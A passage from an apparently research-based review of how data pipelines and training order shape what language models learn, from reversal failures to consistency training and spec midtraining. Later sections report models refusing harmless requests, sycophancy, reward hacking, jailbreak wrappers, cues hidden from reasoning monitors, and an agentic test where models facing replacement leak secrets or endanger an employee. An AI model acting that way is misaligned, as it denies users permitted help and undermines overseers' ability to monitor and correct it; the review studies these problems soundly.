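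Shuffling helped more than rewording, but only when the same person's biography appeared in several orders. A likely reason is that a fixed order gives the model other cues besides the name. If the birth date and birth city always come before the employer, they predict it as well as the name does, since together they nearly always identify one person. In a random order, the birth date comes before the employer half the time, so it does so in all five versions only once in 32 cases, while the name always comes first.

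Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to check where the network stored the facts. With one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token directly before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. By then the model had already processed four other facts. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was nearly 100% before any of the facts had appeared. Across the datasets, the accuracy of probes given only a name closely followed the accuracy on questions.

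This is probably the clearest example in text data of a pipeline choice determining which of several equally predictive cues a model uses. The templates added no facts, and the model and training settings stayed the same.

Not every fact needs several versions, though. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded, shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about these added people. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding Wikipedia and books instead didn't help, so the benefit seems to require text of a similar form. Mixing the questions into pretraining also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions the model had not trained on, even with one biography each.

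### Facts that work in one direction

These biographies always begin with the name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a question gives the description and asks for the name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each group of statements covered 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each, and every paraphrase kept the name and the description in the same order.

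| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in the reverse order, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes and families, other training settings, more data and a question-and-answer format. They also added celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such statements are reversible. None of these changes helped. The paraphrases probably failed because they varied the wording but never the order.

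Let $a$ be the name and $b$ the description. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a sentence with the name first directly trains the prediction of $b$ from $a$, but not of $a$ from $b$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(a\mid b)=\frac{p(b\mid a)\,p(a)}{\sum_{a'}p(b\mid a')\,p(a')}$$

A model could in principle find the answer by comparing all the names $a'$ it has learned, but next-token training on the original sentence doesn't require this comparison.

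The failure also affected behavior. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions that linked a question to a particular answer. The models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instructions mentioned the question first, but less than 7% of the time when they mentioned the answer first.

In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Those figures are a poor guide to how often current models fail on famous people, but the underlying failure persists. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-token training still gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts, including when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The failure is easy to miss in everyday use because the web states many common facts in both directions and models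 can reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

### Adding the missing direction

One remedy is to train on reversed text as well. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to reverse text. Word-by-word reversal turns "Ada Holt built the tide gauge" into "gauge tide the built Holt Ada". Another version keeps names intact, so the reversed sentence ends in "Ada Holt".

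In a test of these methods on the invented biographies, models had to give a person's name from all six facts. Ordinary training scored 0.0%, and reversal that kept names intact scored 99.0%. Word-by-word reversal recovered 99.3% of last names but 0.0% of full names, because it did not preserve the order of the words within a name.

Even reversal with intact names failed when the question gave only a birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after all the facts, so the model seems to link the name to the facts as a group. The same thing happened in the other direction with the single biographies.

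Results on real text were much weaker. When Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model partly on reversed text, it named the celebrity child of a given parent 3.6% of the time. A model trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation did so 0.9% of the time.

Another remedy is to change the prediction task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on reversed facts where Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues kept next-token prediction but placed a copy of each sentence with blanks before the complete sentence. The model could then use the description in the copy to predict a name at the start of the complete sentence. Accuracy on reversed facts rose to 45.0% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0%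 if they never blanked out the part that the reversed question asks for.

They also used a linear probe to test whether the model had learned a single fact that works in both directions. The probe could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored two separate facts, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection. Augmentation can therefore correct a behavior by supplying the missing case, without teaching the model that direction doesn't matter.

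Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a language model to generate the missing cases. They prompted it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to draw conclusions from a document given the rest of the training data as context. Then they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original text and the generated text. On the reversed celebrity facts, accuracy rose from near zero to about the almost perfect level the model reached with the whole dataset in its prompt.

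They also wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with nonsense names. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model reversed some facts correctly, perhaps because related facts provided another route to the answer. Adding inferences improved the results, but questions about a category with only one stated fact remained difficult. Splitting the articles into separate sentences increased the benefit of the added inferences but made ordinary fine-tuning worse, so the effect of splitting can depend on what else the pipeline does.

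### Masking when text is scarce

Masked diffusion language models take blanks much further. For each training sequence, software draws a random share between 0 and 100%, hides about that share of the tokens, and has the model restore them from the visible text on both sides. According to Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026), in *OrderGPT*, this objective is equivalent to predicting tokens one at a time in a random order $\pi$:

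$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[-\sum_t\log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi_t}\mid x_{\pi_1},\dots,x_{\pi_{t-1}}\big)\Big]$$

This loss has the same form as the augmented loss for images, with orders in place of crops. Each view contains the same text but gives the model a different prediction problem.

The extra variety helps most when a model trains many times on the same small collection. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on small amounts of web text. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. With a single epoch, the ordinary model did much better, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65.

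To find out why, the researchers altered ordinary training in other ways. Hiding some input tokens didn't help, nor did randomly dropping attention connections. But training an ordinary model on 16 different token orders brought its loss close to the diffusion model's, so the variety of orders seems to explain much of the advantage.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about hidden tokens in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an ordinary 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens and measured the lowest loss it reached on new text, with the model always reading from left to right.

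| Alteration during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Blank out 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half of the sequences from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually just the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Last two combined, with 5% random replacement | 3.805 | 68 |

Blanks helped here, perhaps because Chen and colleagues replaced each missing token with a visible marker, while Prabhudesai and colleagues blocked attention to missing tokens. Neither study tests this explanation. Combining alterations can also hurt. Random replacement at 15% together with predicting further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than no augmentation, because the wrong tokens damaged the nearby context that the model needed for those predictions.

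Yang and colleagues prove that having to handle random orders can also make a model with limited capacity perform worse, even with unlimited data. When they let a model learn its own order for text, it learned one that matched left to right almost exactly, with an agreement of 0.999, where 1 is identical. The natural order of text is a useful regularity, and a model may benefit from losing it only when it would otherwise overfit.

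*Regret Pre-training* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps text in its natural order. During training, the model makes a second prediction with the later text visible, and is trained to make its ordinary prediction match the second one. In a short run of 4 billion tokens, this raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 30.2% to 33.9%.

### Rephrasing the web

Developers more commonly respond to scarce text by having a language model rewrite it. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using or benefiting from rephrased text. In DatologyAI's own tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks when 40% of its training text was rephrased, compared with 56.6% for ordinary web text. However, DatologyAI rephrased better pages than those in the ordinary web text, so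 part of the gain is due to the pages' content rather than the rephrasing.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half from original web pages and half from rewritten pages from the same collection. The table gives the average score out of 100 on 12 benchmarks.

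| Form of the rewritten half | Score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 11.82 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| Lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |

The Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 1.3 points higher than their own source text. Niklaus and colleagues compare the rewrites with a different web collection, which scored 13.77, and conclude that plain paraphrasing is of little use. The comparison with the source text is a better measure of the effect of rewriting because it holds the source documents fixed.

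The largest gains came from rewriting pages as a different kind of text. The benchmarks include school mathematics and questions about tables, so some rewritten pages resemble the tests. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also finds that different rewrites help with different skills. In its 400-million-parameter models, leaving out reformatted documents mainly lowered world knowledge scores, by 4.6%, while leaving out rephrased ones lowered scores on a test of language understanding by 4.0%.

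*It's All Training* (2026) replaces web text entirely with SYNTH, a synthetic collection with instructions and answer formats written into it. It compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH with identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two models had extra post-training.

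Niklaus and colleagues also tested SYNTH, a collection released in 2025, which scored 10.03, below the unrewritten web pages. Their runs were much shorter and used different tests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but the advantage isn't universal. In both cases the content differs along with the form, so neither result isolates an effect of the pipeline.

### What the rewriter adds

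Some of the benefit of rewritten text may come from what the rewriter adds rather than from seeing the same text in different versions. The studies control for this to different degrees.

| Study | Source of the alterations | Control for added information |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Templates | Strong: every version has the same six facts |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Mechanical reversal | Strong: no new facts |
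| Chen and colleagues | Noise and changes to the prediction task | Strong: the model predicts only tokens of the original text |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Language model | Partial: invented subjects, but hidden conclusions become explicit |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Language models of several sizes | Partial: tests whether a larger rewriter helps |
| *BeyondWeb* | Language model | Partial: compares summaries with newly written text |
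| *It's All Training* | Synthetic collection | None: the content differs from the web text |

Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama write some of the biographies, which shows how easily a rewriting model adds details. The prompt for one invented businesswoman listed six facts, but Llama's biography also included a promotion in 2019, a husband and three children.

Niklaus and colleagues varied the size of the rewriter. With the mathematical format, text from models with 270 million, 1 billion and 27 billion parameters gave scores of 13.80, 15.31 and 14.76, respectively. The largest rewriter didn't give the highest score, which suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from the rewriter's knowledge of the world. *BeyondWeb* reports that simple summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a larger language model. A faithful summary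 adds few facts, so this result also suggests that the form of the text matters.

Neither check rules out that the rewriter's style or reasoning contributed. Even a small model can lay out a problem step by step, including when the source is a web page about tides that may contain no worked solution.

### What rewriting removes

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a language model rewrote web documents as Wikipedia articles, reducing their average length from 1,243 tokens to 708. The limit of 1,024 tokens per rewrite explains some of the reduction, and much of the lost text may have been padding. But rewriting in an encyclopedic style can also easily remove the original's tone and expressions of doubt.

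Suppose a retired harbormaster writes about a tide gauge, "I think Holt built it around 1874, but half the logbooks are missing." A rewriter might turn this into "Holt built the tide gauge in 1874." The rewrite would pass a check that tests only the year, even though it presents the harbormaster's tentative belief as certain. If a model trains on both versions, the year appears in both but the doubt appears in only one, which could teach the model that the doubt is only a matter of style.

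Keeping the originals in the training data, as Niklaus and colleagues do, preserves some examples of doubt. But their benchmarks measure whether answers are right, not whether a model's confidence is justified, so this loss could go unnoticed. Varying prompts in post-training carries a similar risk, as does writing synthetic documents about values, because whoever writes the variants decides what they have in common.

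### Labeling the source

Source labels identify where a text came from without changing the text itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address before its text for most of training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched one trained with ordinary pretraining while using 33% less data. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start of a prompt also made harmful output less common, so the model had learned to associate addresses with ways of writing.

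Training with labels doesn't always help. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with and without labels. When the models were tested without labels, those trained with labels did better than the others if the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, and worse if it wasn't. A model that has relied on labels may be worse at inferring the same information from a short passage.

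Labels could also separate altered text from the original. In their mixed-direction training, Chen and colleagues begin each sequence with a marker for its direction. A similar marker on rewritten pages might let a model learn facts from them without adopting their confident tone elsewhere. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same originals and rewrites, mark the rewrites for only one of them, and compare how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy.

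## How instruction-following becomes tied to features of its training prompts

The wording or layout of a post-training prompt often acts as an unintended source label, revealing which dataset the example belongs to and what kind of answer usually follows. A model can then learn to follow instructions partly by recognizing the dataset.

### How developers assemble post-training data

Developers usually combine separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular skill. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes an early mixture for fine-tuning SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason at length first. In the table, two turns are one question and one answer.

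| Dataset | Reasoning | Examples | Tokens per example | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Conversations | Off | 2,260 | 260 | 7.8 |
| SystemChats | Off | 33,997 | 632 | 6.3 |
| Tulu 3 Personas | Off | 29,970 | 445 | 2 |
| Everyday Conversations, Qwen3 version | On | 2,057 | 1,522 | 4 |
| SystemChats, Qwen3 version | On | 27,436 | 1,071 | 2 |
| s1k-1.1 | On | 835 | 8,859 | 2 |

More than 90% of the training examples with reasoning contained only one answer, and most of the longer conversations had no reasoning. The trained model failed badly at turning on its reasoning after the first exchange. Hugging Face attributes this to a lack of longer conversations with reasoning, and adding them improved the model dramatically.

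A chat template puts all these examples into one format. It adds markers for who wrote each message, a flag that turns reasoning on or off, and a system message, which holds instructions for the whole conversation. At first, a bug deleted the custom system message from every SmolLM3 example. In one example, the assistant helps set up an iPhone in the voice of a vampire, but the bug had removed the instruction to play a vampire. The model trained on this data did not follow the personas it was given and tended to change character in the middle of a conversation.

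The bug's effect came strictly from the pipeline, since the conversations themselves were unchanged. It was easy to miss because fixing it did not change the benchmark scores, and the team had noticed the problem only by chatting with the model. Truncation can do the same kind of damage when it removes a rule but keeps the behavior that follows from it.

### How a format becomes a trigger

Suppose a developer combines a safety dataset, whose prompts are all formal commands, with a household dataset of casual questions:

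| Dataset | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Write a detailed guide to picking a neighbor's lock. | Refusal |
| Safety | Write a detailed guide to forging a prescription. | Refusal |
| Household | how do i unclog a sink | Advice |
| Household | how do i get wax off a tablecloth | Advice |

In the training examples, the form of the prompt predicts refusals just as accurately as the harmfulness of the request. A model that relies on form would therefore refuse the command "Write a detailed guide to descaling a kettle." The developer could prevent this by adding a casual question about picking locks, paired with a refusal, and a formal command about sinks, answered with advice. Harmfulness would then predict all six answers, but form would predict only four.

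*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens often because each chunk of post-training data has incidental patterns that its makers didn't notice.

### Failures in released models

Murray and colleagues tested then-current models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. GPT-5.1 turned a few sentences about what to do in different weather into a Python program.

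The arithmetic failure depends on wording in a way that is hard to explain. In 20 tries each, Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It also answered no to most other small sums, but not to those that add a number to itself.

To find such failures systematically, they built a search tool called SURF. It needs only a description of the failure and access to the model's answers:

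1. A language model describes the prompts in a public dataset by short features, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no".
2. SURF draws up to five features at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round produces about 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts. A feature's weight in the next draw is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it.

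Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. The table shows what share of the 75 final prompts produced a real failure.

| Model | Needless refusal | Wrong contradiction | Analysis that ignores other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
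| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often users run into the failures. When Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts from the search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each, the models still typically failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made its models fail much less often, but didn't eliminate the failures.

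### Tracing failures to the data

The developers of most of these models don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Their second tool, TURF, starts from one bad answer. It identifies the feature of the answer most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 closest matches among features of the training answers. It then counts how often each feature appears in the prompts that go with those training answers. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

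Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt merely used formal words. TURF counted elaborate vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. Much smaller patterns can also affect behavior. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples concern Tülu 3's own identity, but the model sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

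TURF's count doesn't correct for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature could rank highest just because it is common. Experiments that change either the prompt or the data provide better evidence.

In one of Tülu 3's mathematics training datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Many of the answers in that dataset use a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other problems, without changing their meaning, made Tülu 3 use this library 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output. In another test, phrasing 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction prompts made its answers 70% shorter and lowered its accuracy by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training data, hardly changed.

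The clearest causal test concerns false premises. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny true facts too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples and of matching questions about real inventors. Removing the false-premise examples or adding questions about real inventors made the model deny fewer true facts, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Removing the larger dataset that teaches the model to push back also made it deny fewer true facts, so the habit didn't come from the 250 examples alone.

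Later training didn't reliably remove such habits. Reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 followed accidental patterns most consistently, but the 405-billion-parameter version learned them too.

Preference training can also tie a behavior to one kind of prompt, and such a behavior can be missed in an average score. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examines direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Training on a public set of about 260,000 pairs hardly changed the model's average sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user. But the model started to praise users who sent pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions.

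Most of these experiments add, remove or rewrite examples, so they are evidence about the content of training data. They show how easily a model adopts an accidental cue. The pipeline can influence how easily this happens by changing how prompts look while keeping their answers the same.

### Which tokens count toward the loss

During fine-tuning, developers often calculate the loss on the assistant's answers only. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this as

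$$L=-\sum_j m_j\log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j})$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if token $t_j$ belongs to an answer and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the prompt and can use anything in it, but it isn't trained to write prompts itself. This loss masking therefore does nothing to stop a format from becoming a trigger.

In fine-tuning, a developer can reword a prompt without changing the tokens the model has to predict, much as in image classification a developer can alter an image without changing its label. The model can then learn to ignore the wording.

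It is less clear whether masking helps in general. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including the prompt in the loss, except for the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) weights prompt and answer tokens separately, out of concern that a model trained only on answers may overfit to common answer patterns and struggle with unfamiliar prompts. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) found an average score of 39.4 with the prompt included and 38.7 with it masked in a controlled comparison on mathematics in African languages. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8 with the prompt included and 29.7 with it masked. These accuracy differences are small, and they don't show which features of a prompt the model relies on.

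Packing can also change how a model treats its prompt. *Packing Analysis* (2024), which covers models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, reports that packing datasets of only single-turn conversations can significantly lower scores on few-shot tests, where the prompt includes solved examples. One possible reason is that packing places each conversation after unrelated ones, so the model learns to ignore earlier exchanges, which solved examples closely resemble.

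### Varying the prompt

The accuracy of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models varied by as much as 15 percentage points on the same questions, depending on how the prompt was worded. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how the company used software to turn 50 hand-written combinations of introductions and answer formats into instructions that varied in tone, strictness, length, order and other features. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25% standard and 75% varied prompts, and the model's sensitivity to phrasing fell by about half.

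*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trained models on the same questions in up to four answer formats, including multiple choice and open answers. The models solved more questions and were more consistent across formats. Extra multiple-choice training alone couldn't account for the gains, so the variety of formats seems to matter. Larger models were more robust, but they still solved some questions in one format and failed them in another.

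### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training goes further and deliberately targets a particular cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, first had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions with step-by-step reasoning. Then they added a remark to each question in which the user suggests an answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway:

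$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{cue}}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before this training. The target is the model's own response $y$ to the clean question, so no one has to know the right answer. The suggested answer was random and sometimes correct, so the training gave the model no incentive to do the opposite of what the user suggested.

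The table shows how much more often a cue led the model to a particular wrong answer. The control trained on its own responses to clean questions. (For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the figures are how often the answer changed.)

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
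| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training also reduced the effect of cues the model had never trained on, and varied wording helped. Chua and colleagues reduced that effect by 37% when they trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, but by only 20% when they used one version. However, the model's answers did not become more consistent across paraphrases of the question itself. This fits the theory on image augmentation, in which the network learns to discard only what the augmentation varies.

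Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated this on newer models and added a version that works on internal activity. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the model's activity at layer $l$ and token $t$, averaged over the tokens that end both prompts. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on responses and 80.1% after training on activity. Its score on a broad knowledge test rose slightly in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and went from 86.0% to 89.2% with training on responses.

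### What else consistency training changes

Consistency training can teach a model to ignore too much of its prompt. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

The method had a larger drawback when Irpan and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in something like a role-play to get around a refusal. Training on responses lowered the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also lowered the share of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model answered, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Every wrapped request in the training data was harmful and ended in a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse in response to the wrapper, which it was meant to ignore. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks to the training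 data would help, as the extra examples would in the invented safety dataset.

Training on responses can also make a cue's influence harder to detect by monitoring the model's reasoning. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a cue still changed the model's answer after this training, the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning much less often than before. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions one, and training penalizes the mention along with the bias.

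The method also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had deliberately made sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user always gives the correct answer and the assistant confirms it. A model could fit those examples equally well by checking the answer or by simply agreeing, and these models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Training on internal activity then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. Training on responses raised it by 10 points, with less consistent results. Both methods sharply reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

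Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to how the models behaved on clean prompts. The models Irpan and colleagues used were mostly honest on those prompts, so copying the clean responses spread that honesty to other prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic on clean prompts.

### Which differences should matter

A model that follows instructions has to respond differently to different prompts. It should write differently for children than for engineers, and it should play a vampire when given that role in the system message. A pipeline that varied everything in the prompt but kept the answer fixed would train the model to ignore its instructions.

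Pairs of training examples can teach a model which differences between prompts matter. If two prompts differ only in tone and have the same answer, tone doesn't help predict it. If they differ only in one instruction and have different answers, only that instruction predicts which answer follows. For models with optional reasoning, Hugging Face recommends the second kind of pair, ideally with parallel examples for the two modes.

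Reinforcement learning can weaken a model's learned distinction between kinds of prompts if the reward doesn't depend on that distinction. When Hugging Face rewarded SmolLM3 for correct mathematics with reasoning switched off, the model began writing out long reasoning anyway. A penalty for long answers brought this under control.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a behavior that spread beyond its intended condition. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style only under a personality setting called "Nerdy", but mentions of goblins also increased in answers without that setting. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, mentioned goblins even more often because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. In Tülu 3, by contrast, behaviors became tied to conditions that its developers never intended.

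Imran and colleagues offer a way to be more selective. Their method, rate matching, doesn't make the model copy a whole response. It samples many answers with and without the cue and compares how often the model shows one chosen behavior, such as picking the answer the user suggested. If that rate is $p$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it, each answer to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

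$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if not. With rates of 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the suggestion earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reward leaves the model free to mention the suggestion in its reasoning.

Rate matching reduced the influence of cues not used in training as much as ordinary consistency training did in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than it did in GPT-OSS 20B. Both models mentioned these cues about as often as before or more often, but GPT-OSS became less likely to mention the cue used in its training. The developer still has to decide which behavior should stay constant and which prompts to compare.

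## How training documents and their timing affect which values generalize

Developers can show a model how to behave in only a small fraction of the situations it will face. Value generalization here means the choices a model makes in situations unlike its training examples. The definition covers what a model does rather than what it says it values, because a model can state a principle and then act against it.

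Researchers can measure which values generalize by training a model on examples that two different values explain equally well, then testing it where those values lead to different choices. Most experiments so far change which documents the model trains on, or at what stage. They rarely change how the pipeline packs, cuts or deduplicates the documents, so they mainly provide evidence about the effects of content and, where only the stage differs, of order.

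### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect either valuing affordability or favoring American products, and the transcripts don't indicate which.

The two models differed in an earlier midtraining stage. Li and colleagues wrote two Model Specs, documents in which a developer describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on the cheese transcripts.

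The affordability model preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts showed these values less strongly, so both the documents and the transcripts contributed.

This effect comes from the content of the documents, which give a reason that the transcripts lack. But it also shows that text from one stage of training can affect what a model learns from ambiguous examples in a later stage.

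Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can leak company secrets or endanger an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only single chat exchanges. Training on documents about a spec that discussed self-preservation and then fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

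After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 also needed about 40 times fewer chat examples to reach the same result. However, Qwen3 got close to zero even without the documents when it was trained on 80,000 examples that included reasoning. The documents may therefore help less when a model trains on many examples that include reasoning, or the test may have become too easy to show their benefit.

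In another comparison, three specs contained the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the last added more detailed subrules. Both longer specs improved behavior. Explaining the reasons worked best at keeping a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

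### Documents about AI in pretraining

Ordinary web text contains a lot of discussion about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether this discussion affects how models behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens.

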